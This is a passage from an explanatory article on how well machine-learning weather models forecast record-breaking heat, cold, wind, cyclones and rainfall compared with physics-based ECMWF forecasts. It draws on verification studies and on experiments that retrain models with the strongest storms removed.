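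The same team found that machine-learning models underestimated the highest danger levels during a humid heatwave in Bangladesh in 2023. This comparison was less direct because the models do not forecast humidity near the ground, so the researchers had to use a substitute. But the team's results for the Texas cold wave of February 2021 favoured the machine-learning models.

### A test on almost 250,000 records

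Three of the five researchers who wrote that study then took part in a global test. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues released a first version of their paper in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. *Science Advances* published the final version in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

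A temperature or wind speed in the test year, 2020, counted as a record if it was beyond the highest or lowest temperature, or above the highest wind speed, in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at midnight or noon Greenwich time, so a large heatwave can produce thousands. Even so, only about one in 1,100 combinations of grid cell and time was a heat record.

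Across all weather, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three machine-learning models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after day five.

The machine-learning models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool in record heat, too warm in record cold and too weak in record wind. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its errors on cold records were nearly the same at every margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the machine-learning forecasts behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in the training data. Fischer, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, told Tandon that the study was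 a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

The result held in 2018 and across seasons and climate zones. It also held when Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, HRES-fc0, even though the operational GraphCast had been trained on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

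Zhang and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the machine-learning models' forecasts of where and when records would occur. They interpret this as a tendency to make errors on the same events, perhaps because all three models learned the same biases from ERA5. If so, a forecaster who checks one machine-learning model against another will catch fewer errors than expected. But any two accurate models would also be correlated, since both would forecast many of the records that happen. Comparing only the misses would be a better test. If two models each missed 40% of records independently, they would miss the same record 16% of the time, and a much higher figure would suggest that they share weaknesses or that some records are hard for any model to forecast.

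### Did the choice of cases decide the result?

Scoring models only on the records that occurred can reward exaggerated forecasts, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests.

One test used precision and recall, which together account for false alarms and misses. The researchers measured both after shifting all of a model's forecasts up or down by different amounts, up to 1.5 standard deviations. An upward shift can compensate for a model's tendency to underpredict extreme heat, because it turns forecasts just short of a heat record into forecasts of one. HRES still had higher precision than each machine-learning model at the same recall.

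The other test included only cases in which operational GraphCast and HRES both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. Because these cases include false alarms, a model no longer gains an advantage by exaggerating. HRES again had lower errors, although on far fewer cases.

These tests address how cases are selected, but which model scores better can still depend on the dataset used to verify the forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the second test for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the version of GraphCast that starts from ERA5. In two-day forecasts where both models predicted record heat, GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5 (1.07 °C, versus 1.31 °C for HRES), but HRES had the lower RMSE against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C, versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

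The main comparison by Zhang and colleagues had a related problem. They used ERA5 to identify records but measured HRES's errors against HRES-fc0, which often shows less extreme weather in those cases. This made HRES's task easier. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data, HRES's error measured this way was 0.87 °C on heat records, lower than its 0.96 °C in all weather. When they used HRES-fc0 both to identify the records and to measure the errors, HRES's error rose to 1.16 °C. HRES was still more accurate than GraphCast, whose error was 1.80 °C, but GraphCast was at a disadvantage because it had started from ERA5.

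### Recalibrating the single forecasts

In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues published the first detailed reply. They compared the same four models using potential CRPS, which converts single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. They scored all the models' forecasts for 2020 against ERA5 and included records of air pressure and daily rainfall.

GraphCast beat HRES on every type of record at every lead time once the forecasts were converted to probabilities. GraphCast's forecasts may stop short of the record, but their ranking from low to high contained more information than HRES's about when records would fall. Using ERA5 probably helped GraphCast, which was trained on it. A weather service also could not count on the full gain, because the method fits the probabilities to the same outcomes used to score them.

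Zhang joined some of these critics for a follow-up study in October. Biegert and colleagues scored forecasts for 2022 from HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, all against HRES-fc0. The table combines lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat records forecast per record observed | Cold | Wind | Heat records missed | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
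| HRES | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 47% | 49% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 82% | 94% | 96% |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 73% | 65% | 90% |

An ideal single simulation would forecast records as often as they occur, so its ratio of forecast to observed records would be 1. HRES comes close to this for cold and wind but forecasts about 50% too many heat records. A forecast of the conditional mean, the average of all possible outcomes, has to have a ratio below 1 because it predicts a record only when that average breaks the existing one.

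HRES usually gave the best forecasts of the records that occurred. After recalibration, HRES was still best at short lead times, but Aurora was best on heat at day ten, and Aurora and GraphCast did better than HRES on cold at medium to long lead times. For wind, the differences between the models shrank as the lead time grew.

Biegert and colleagues then separated two reasons for a poor score on extremes. A model's forecasts may fail to distinguish situations that produce records from those that don't, or they may distinguish them but be consistently too high or too low. The four models differed little in how well they distinguished these situations, although Pangu-Weather was the weakest. Most of the difference between their scores came from consistent errors in the forecast values. The single machine-learning forecasts therefore contained about as much information on coming records as HRES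 did, but users had to correct the values to benefit from it. Without correction, the wind forecasts from each machine-learning model missed at least 90% of the records.

### Ensembles and record heat

Zhang and colleagues initially tested only deterministic models. They expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because these models learn from the same historical data. In slides for a May 2026 conference talk, also titled *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, they described their evaluation of probabilistic models as ongoing.

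Wessel and colleagues published such an evaluation in October, covering heat over land in 2022. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble, both with and without a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. WeatherGen is their name for the operational version of GenCast and is unrelated to ArchesWeatherGen. They used HRES-fc0 as the main reference.

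| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast, 12 hours to 5 days ahead | Records forecast per record observed, 3 days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records over the IFS ensemble, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 39–45% | 0.68 | — |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 9–16% | 1.39 | 14% |
| GenCast (operational) | 11–21% | about 1.05 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 1.03 | 24% |

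The first column is not a reliable measure of skill, although it shows the most striking difference. Even a perfect ensemble will often miss a record that was unlikely. If the true chance of a record is 2.3% and the record does occur, it will be hotter than all 50 members of a perfect ensemble about 59% of the time, compared with 4% if the chance was 50%. An ensemble can improve its figure in this column by detecting dangerous situations earlier, but also by spreading its forecasts more widely.

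The corrected IFS ensemble did as well as the machine-learning models on this measure, so most of the gap comes from a known fault of the raw IFS ensemble, whose surface temperature forecasts are too close together and too often too low. However, the correction made the ensemble forecast about 39% too many records.

The Brier score takes those false alarms into account. Based on the figures in the table, WeatherNext 2's score was about 12% better than the corrected IFS ensemble's, which is again the fairer comparison, and GenCast's was about 8% better. The advantage over the raw IFS ensemble shrank from about 30% at 12 hours ahead to 14–18% at five days, and it also varied by region. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, GenCast was only 1–2% better on records three days ahead, while WeatherNext 2 was 9–12% better.

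### The July 2022 heatwave in Europe

Wessel and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasts for noon Greenwich time on 19 July 2022, when London, Paris and Brussels broke their previous records. WeatherNext 2 was trained only on data up to 2021, so its training data did not include this heatwave.

For London, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every temperature forecast in the IFS ensemble was too low, while the machine-learning ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

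Results were less one-sided in the other two cities. In Paris, all the models captured the heat, but the machine-learning ensembles settled on the right temperature earlier. In Brussels, the machine-learning ensembles first forecast temperatures that were too high and corrected this at shorter lead times, while the IFS ensemble was too cool at every lead time, even after statistical correction.

### A different result against ERA5

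The advantage became much less clear when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference. WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast still had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for heat records in 84-hour forecasts, which are valid at noon in Greenwich, when it is daytime over most land. The IFS ensemble was better in 72-hour forecasts, which are mostly valid at night. Most of the machine-learning models' deficit came from forecasts of records that appear only in HRES-fc0, which count as false alarms against ERA5.

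A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in forecasts for 2020. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. At least one machine-learning model therefore beat the IFS ensemble on each reference dataset, but none of the three clearly beat it on both. These models also learn how a particular dataset represents temperature, for example in mountains.

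Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the better reference, and the weather station data support their main result. At the stations, WeatherNext 2's lead in Brier score grew from 10% at 72 hours to 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast's grew from 7% to 16%. About 62% of station records were hotter than every IFS forecast, compared with about 51% for the machine-learning ensembles.

These leads are over the IFS ensemble without statistical correction. Correction alone improved the IFS ensemble's score on the grid by 14%, which is more than WeatherNext 2's 72-hour lead at stations. Correcting both kinds of forecast at each station could therefore change the size of the lead considerably.

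### Farther beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether ensembles keep their advantage when the weather goes well past the old record. They compared WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast) and the simpler U-Cast with the IFS ensemble on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They used a coarse 1.5° grid, with ERA5 as the main reference.

They set the first thresholds at the 1979–2021 record, then moved them outwards in steps. They measured the steps in standard deviations of the yearly extremes for each place and month, so a step covers more degrees where the extremes vary more from year to year. They scored the forecasts at each threshold by threshold-weighted CRPS.

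In two-day heat forecasts, the four machine-learning models improved on the IFS ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. In ten-day forecasts, they improved on it by 2–10% and 26–46%, respectively. The larger improvement at the higher threshold suggests that the models can forecast heat beyond the local record.

Part of the reason is that the IFS ensemble predicted about eight times too many extremes at the higher threshold two days ahead, so a model could improve on it greatly just by avoiding false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the IFS's typical climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which supplied the thresholds. This mismatch may explain some of the machine-learning models' growing lead.

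WeatherNext 2 did worse than the IFS ensemble when heat records actually occurred. Its ordinary CRPS was 3% higher for cases above the old record and 18% higher for cases more than two standard deviations above it. However, this comparison ignores false alarms. Only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Neither the poor result on those 28 cases nor the large improvement across all cases shows how well WeatherNext 2 would forecast the next heatwave of that severity.

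The evidence for cold is more convincing. At the old record, the four models were 34–41% better than the IFS ensemble two days ahead. Two standard deviations beyond it, WeatherNext 2's lead grew to 42%, while ArchesWeatherGen's fell from 41% to 20%. All four had lower tail errors than the IFS ensemble on the 203 extremes that occurred at this threshold. WeatherNext 2's average was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C. The improvement therefore came from better forecasts of the cold itself, though there were slightly more false alarms.

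For wind two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at the old record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage farther beyond the record and at longer lead times. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, both were about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast more than five times as many wind extremes as occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at every threshold and lead time. GenCast-mini is a deliberately small model, so its poor results are weak evidence about the full GenCast.

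The results again depended on the reference dataset. ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini were generally worse than the IFS ensemble at the heat-record threshold when scored against HRES-fc0. Their results improved at higher thresholds, where most were better than the ensemble's. All three models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it.

### How much of the physics-based lead remains

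The original finding holds up best for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues also compared the deterministic forecasts for 2020 using either of two reference datasets to choose the records and either to measure the errors, which gives four combinations. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts on wind records, in m/s.

| Model | Records from ERA5, errors against ERA5 | Records from ERA5, errors against HRES-fc0 | Records from HRES-fc0, errors against ERA5 | Records from HRES-fc0, errors against HRES-fc0 |
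|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.60 | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.60 |
| FuXi | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

HRES had the lowest error in every column, and also five and ten days ahead. For heat and cold, however, the ranking could reverse depending on the dataset used to measure the errors. A likely reason for the difference is that averaging wind components weakens deterministic wind forecasts even if the model can extrapolate. HRES's lead on wind also depends on selecting cases by their outcome. When HRES and a machine-learning model both forecast a wind record, the machine-learning model had the lower error against ERA5.

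The evidence for an upper limit on what the models can forecast is weaker. Suppose temperatures at some place vary around their average m with a standard deviation S, and a perfect forecast of the conditional mean has errors with a standard deviation σ. If both follow normal distributions, the average shortfall on days that reach temperature y is

(σ/S)² × (y − m)

The shortfall grows in a straight line, so even a perfect forecast would produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. The expected slope depends on how much temperatures vary in a place. With forecast errors of 1 °C and temperatures that vary by 1.5 °C, as they might in the tropics, each further degree adds 0.44 °C to the shortfall. Where temperatures vary by 4 °C, it adds only 0.06 °C. Selecting extreme days could therefore explain a steep increase in the tropics but not in places with very changeable weather, and Zhang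 and colleagues found underprediction in both.

Selection alone cannot explain why HRES did better either, because it does not favour a forecast merely for being sharp. For heat, HRES probably benefited partly from forecasting too many records. Its finer grid may also have helped, and its own starting states often served as the reference.

Messori and colleagues concluded in their November 2026 review that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than machine-learning models. They relied mainly on Zhang and colleagues' study and a few case studies, because only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed dealt with records. They considered only peer-reviewed papers, which excluded the replies of June and October. They mention that unpublished work has produced contrasting results and call for independent tests of machine-learning ensembles. The October studies by Wessel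 and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues are tests of this kind, so the review's conclusion fits deterministic models better than the field as a whole.

The case studies in the review suggest that machine-learning models can predict when and where record-breaking weather will occur but still misjudge how extreme it will be. In December 2022, a cold front lowered temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, machine-learning models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the machine-learning models did not reproduce the sharp temperature contrast. For the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast predicted the location better than HRES did but the total amount less accurately.

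Newer evidence favours machine-learning ensembles for record heat, but the two studies behind it overlap. Both tested WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble on forecasts for 2022, so they share many of the same heatwaves and some of the same forecasts. ECMWF has since given the IFS ensemble a finer grid. Neither study covered rain, and Van Velthoven and colleagues' 1.5° grid was too coarse to test the gusts and local wind peaks that cause most storm damage.

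## Can a model forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data?

Most record-breaking events tested so far were local records. A global model can forecast these well without going beyond its training data if that data includes similar weather from elsewhere.

The way developers prepare the data also makes local records less unusual in the model's inputs. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that climate scientists usually compare an event with local statistics, while many machine-learning models rescale each variable by its global mean and standard deviation. If the mean were 10 °C and the standard deviation 20 °C, a temperature of 40 °C would enter the network as (40 − 10) / 20 = 1.5 in both London and Seville, although it is far more unusual in London.

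Machine-learning ensembles have performed well on events that exceed local records, and Van Velthoven and colleagues see this as a challenge to the claim that such models generally fail beyond historical extremes. But those results don't show how the models would handle a gray swan, an event stronger than any in the whole archive. Gray swans are too rare to test directly, so researchers remove strong events from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it can forecast them.

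### A test with three equations

The simplest version of this experiment uses a system from 1963, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reduced the overturning of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x, y and z describe the state of the fluid, and σ, ρ and β are constants. With the usual constants, the state never repeats exactly but stays on a butterfly-shaped figure called the attractor.

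Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, trained neural networks on this system. A network trained on data from the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly. When they left part of the attractor out of the training data, the network did very badly in that part, according to the later review by Messori and colleagues.

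The same three equations apply everywhere on the attractor, so a network that had learned them would also have worked in the part missing from its training data. This network had instead learned an approximation that held only near that data. A weather model has an advantage over this network, because similar weather occurs in many places and what the model learns from one place may improve its forecasts for another.

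### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment with FourCastNet, an early deterministic model from Nvidia. They chose it because its training code was public and it took much less computing power to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They had to train every network from scratch, since an existing one would already have learned from the storms they wanted to leave out. Each network took about a week to train on four GPUs.

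The full training data were ERA5 states from 1979 to 2015. To make a version without strong cyclones, Sun and colleagues removed every state where sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. In ERA5, that threshold roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above. They also removed the two states before each one, because part of the training looked two steps ahead. This removed a quarter of the data.

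Losing so much data might itself make a network worse, so a control version was trained without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong cyclones and the same balance of seasons. Two further versions were each trained without the strong cyclones from just one ocean basin.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About as good as with all data |
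| No strong cyclones anywhere in the tropics | Storms weakened or almost stopped strengthening |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthened, but less than with all data |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthened, but less than with all data |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset, starting from different random values, to check that the results did not depend on chance in training.

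The researchers tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5 storms, although ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones and more than 20 storms actually reached that category. For each storm, they ran the five networks from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts. One set of forecasts started a day before the storm passed the 988 hPa threshold, and another a day after.

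The difference is clear in the forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by about 140 km/h within 24 hours in September 2023. The networks trained on all the data, or on the random selection, forecast the rapid strengthening about a day late, and almost all their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for the whole five days.

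The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began before the threshold, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some of the first day's strengthening. Near 988 hPa the strengthening slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the storm was already past the threshold at the start, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

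A weather service that checked only the usual scores would have missed this failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well.

All 255 forecasts for Lee agreed on a much weaker storm, so they also gave no sign that anything was wrong. They agreed partly because Sun and colleagues had reduced the differences between the starting states to a tenth of those in ECMWF's data. Even so, a forecaster would have seen a plausible, moderate hurricane.

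### How much of the failure comes from the method?

The missing storms are the obvious cause of the difference between the versions, but removing them also changes what a network learns about weaker storms from the remaining data. Smoothing can't explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues trained all the versions in the same way. A lack of physical consistency doesn't explain it either, because the networks trained on all the data also failed to keep wind and pressure in balance.

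Suppose that storms with a pressure of 992 hPa develop in four equally common ways over the next 12 hours:

| Change in pressure | Pressure after 12 hours | Kept in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| −12 hPa | 980 hPa | no |
| −6 hPa | 986 hPa | no |
| 0 | 992 hPa | yes |
| +6 hPa | 998 hPa | yes |

On average, these storms strengthen by 3 hPa, but in the remaining data they weaken by 3 hPa because the removal rule took out every case that later strengthened past 988 hPa. A network trained on these data would correctly learn that storms near the threshold tend to weaken. If it extended that trend to stronger storms, it would forecast weakening for them too, as FourCastNet did.

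An experiment that removes storms above a set strength from the training data may exaggerate how abruptly a model would fail in practice, because it removes many storms at a sharp cut-off. A real archive also contains no storm stronger than its own record, but examples become scarcer gradually as storms approach that record.

The gap between training and test was also wide, from 988 hPa to below 970 hPa, so the networks had to skip most of the range of major hurricanes. The experiment is strong evidence that FourCastNet could not learn about the most violent cyclones from weak ones. It is weaker evidence about a storm only slightly stronger than the strongest in the archive, which is the kind of gray swan a weather service is most likely to encounter first.

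### What carries over from one place to another

Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin did much better there than networks trained without strong cyclones from any basin. They forecast that every storm tested in that basin would strengthen, with pressure falling well below 970 hPa in many of them. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on all the data.

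Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising. The model seems to have learned something about strong cyclones that holds in both oceans. Because its inputs implicitly contain the location, it could have learned that very low pressure occurs in the Atlantic but not in the Pacific.

The transfer was incomplete, perhaps because these networks had fewer strong storms to learn from. That explanation fits the Pacific better than the Atlantic. Western Pacific cyclones accounted for about half of the states removed from the training data for the version without any strong storms, but Atlantic cyclones accounted for only about 9%. The networks trained without Atlantic examples therefore kept most of the strong storms and still did worse on Atlantic ones. Training on storms from the same basin may itself help, although the test included few Atlantic storms.

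Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. Even the training data without strong tropical cyclones contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, so the network had learned to produce such low values. A simple limit on the values it could output therefore does not explain its failure in the tropics.

Tropical cyclones draw their energy from water vapour that condenses in rising air, and their strongest winds blow close to the centre. Mid-latitude storms grow from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds have a different pattern. In ERA5, tropical winds increase markedly as the pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, while low pressure in the middle latitudes often comes with light winds. What a network learns from one kind of storm therefore applies poorly to the other.

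### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. The rain flooded the city and caused insured losses of about $3 billion. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses this storm to study how a model can forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region. *Science Advances* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

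The figures below are for rain over 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 km around the city.

| | Peak rainfall |
|---|---|
| Highest value for the area in the training data | 33 mm |
| The 2024 event in ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast and AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast and AIFS predicted the timing and location of the rain well, and AIFS was about as good as GraphCast seven to eight days ahead. FuXi's one-day forecast went well above the old maximum, but its five-day forecast stayed below it. This is more likely due to smoothing at longer lead times than to a failure to extrapolate.

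Physics-based forecasts did well too. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, ECMWF's account of the event by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that the IFS ensemble signalled extreme rain about ten days ahead. AIFS showed the signal one to two days later. The rain was unusually predictable because a large weather system drove it. The amount in Dubai was still uncertain even on the last day, when members of the IFS ensemble ranged from 20 to almost 200 mm. The case shows that machine-learning models can forecast far more rain than a region has had before, but it doesn't show that they do so better than physics-based models.

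### Extrapolation and translocation

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could have made this forecast. One is extrapolation, in which the model learns from weaker storms near Dubai and predicts what a stronger one would do. The other is translocation, in which the model learns from storms of the same kind in other regions that were at least as strong, and applies this to Dubai.

The training data contained many examples that could support translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from storms in one region to another. The Dubai rain came from a mid-latitude storm that carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards. The wind and humidity were each within the range previously seen in the area, but their combination was new there. Elsewhere between 20°N and 50°N, storms of the same type had often brought as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

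To test whether GraphCast relied on those storms, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours in the training data. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the existing model further. The model's rainfall forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the large-scale weather pattern correctly, and its average scores over 72 forecasts from 2024 hardly changed.

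The capping experiment is good evidence that GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai depended on what it had learned elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. The cap replaced correct rainfall values with false ones, so the further training taught GraphCast that storms like Dubai's never bring more than 30 mm. Removing the storms from the training data, as in the cyclone experiment, would have left the model without examples instead of giving it wrong ones. Sun and colleagues considered retraining GraphCast from scratch too expensive.

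Sun and colleagues also calculated how much a small change in the input at each location on the globe would alter the rain predicted for Dubai six hours later. In both GraphCast and AIFS, the forecast depended on locations much too far away for their weather to reach Dubai in that time. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models learned from distant storms. A simpler explanation for the transfer between regions is that a network applies many of the same parameters everywhere, so training on a storm in Florida also changes its forecasts for Dubai.

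Translocation does not guarantee a good forecast, even when the training data contains stronger examples. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls from this type of storm in 2020–2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier cases. Some shortfall is expected because the researchers chose the events for their heavy rainfall and GraphCast smooths its forecasts.

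### Do today's probabilistic models have the same limit?

Sun and colleagues expect other machine-learning models to share FourCastNet's inability to extrapolate, because they all learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past examples. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* gives a theoretical argument for part of this view. It derives a formula in which how much a model underestimates events stronger than any in its training data depends on the loss function and the training data, but not on the architecture, if the network is large enough.

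If that is right, FourCastNet's age and design give little reason to doubt that its results apply to GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. There is more reason to doubt that they apply to GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and AIFS ENS, which were trained to produce a range of outcomes. The same paper cites a diffusion model that covered extreme values better when it started from random noise with more frequent large values, which suggests the training method can make a difference.

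Probabilistic training does not solve the problem by itself. In the example with storms at 992 hPa, the data left after the removal contain only two outcomes, no change and a rise of 6 hPa. A model trained on CRPS would get its best score by assigning each a 50% chance and strengthening a 0% chance. Its forecasts would be sharp and well calibrated on the training data, but they would miss every storm that later became violent.

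There is some direct evidence that diffusion models can also drift back towards conditions like those in their training data. *WIND* (2026) presents a diffusion model and tests it on a climate warmer than the one it was trained on. Without correction, the model drifted back towards its training climate and significantly underestimated an extreme event. Holding the global average at the warmer level stopped the drift. The test shifted the whole climate instead of adding one exceptional storm, so it is only indirectly relevant to hurricanes.

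A newer removal experiment gives a more favourable result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model called StormGen on ten years of hourly rainfall over south-east Texas. They left 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity out of the training data, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Given the first hours of each omitted storm, StormGen generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak intensity.

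StormGen can therefore produce storms outside the range it was trained on, but the test did not show that it can predict when one will occur. Tsao and colleagues instructed it to generate an extreme storm, which a forecaster would not know to do. They also tested it only on storms that did become extreme, so the test could not detect false alarms. For Harvey, its median forecast of 24-hour rainfall over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, about 60% above the 168 mm in the reference data. The preprint also reports conflicting results for a separate flood test. One part says coverage rose from 60% to 76%, and another says it rose from 72% to 97%.

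Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, also show that a weather model can produce storms beyond the historical record. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to its starting state that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. However, nobody can check this storm against a real outcome, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

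Researchers can test this in a simulated climate. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a deterministic network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and compared it with 50,000 PlaSim simulations of a summer. On its own, the network misjudged how often week-long heatwaves occur, even those expected once every few decades. Its training data should have contained several heatwaves of that kind, so the error was not only a failure to extrapolate.

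Yet the same network was good at identifying which simulations were heading for extreme heat. Lancelin and colleagues used its forecasts to decide which PlaSim runs to copy and which to stop. With 400 runs at a time, they accurately estimated the strength of heatwaves that occur as rarely as once in 50,000 years. A network can therefore contain useful information about events far beyond its training data even when its forecasts of them are wrong. Recalibration showed something similar for GraphCast's forecasts of records.

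None of these experiments retrained GenCast, WeatherNext 2 or AIFS ENS without the strongest storms. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues named this kind of retraining as a way to measure how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar events in the training data. Good forecasts of recent hurricanes can't settle the question. For example, Google DeepMind's cyclone model forecast Hurricane Melissa well, but its training data included many other Category 5 storms.

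## Do the forecasts obey the laws of physics, and does their accuracy depend on it?

Machine-learning weather models reproduce many of the large-scale patterns that the laws of motion produce, but they often break those laws at small scales. This hardly lowers their average scores, and some experiments suggest that a model closer to the real physics would forecast large weather systems less accurately. For extreme events, the effect depends on which law a model breaks and how people use the forecast.

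### Wind and pressure around a storm

A forecast is physically consistent if its variables fit together as the laws of physics require. One common test is gradient-wind balance, which links wind and pressure in the air circling a storm. The pressure difference pulls this air towards the centre, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, push it outwards. When these forces cancel,

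V²/r + fV = g ∂Z/∂r

Here V is the speed of the wind around the storm, r the distance from the centre, f the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude and g the acceleration due to gravity. Z is the height at which the pressure has a given value, such as 500 hPa. It is lowest at the centre of the storm, and ∂Z/∂r is how steeply it rises outwards.

At 20° latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 m/s requires a rise of about 5.4 metres per kilometre. Half that slope fits a wind of 35 m/s, so a forecast that combines the gentler slope with a 50 m/s wind is inconsistent. But a forecast of the gentler slope and 35 m/s would be balanced even if the real wind were 50 m/s.

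Sun and colleagues ran this test on the FourCastNet networks they had trained with and without strong tropical cyclones. In ERA5, the balance held at every distance from the centre of the Category 5 storms, as expected, because ERA5 comes largely from a physics-based model. In the forecasts, the balance did not hold within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had been trained on all the data. The wind implied by the pressure field was about as strong as the forecast wind but peaked too far from the centre.

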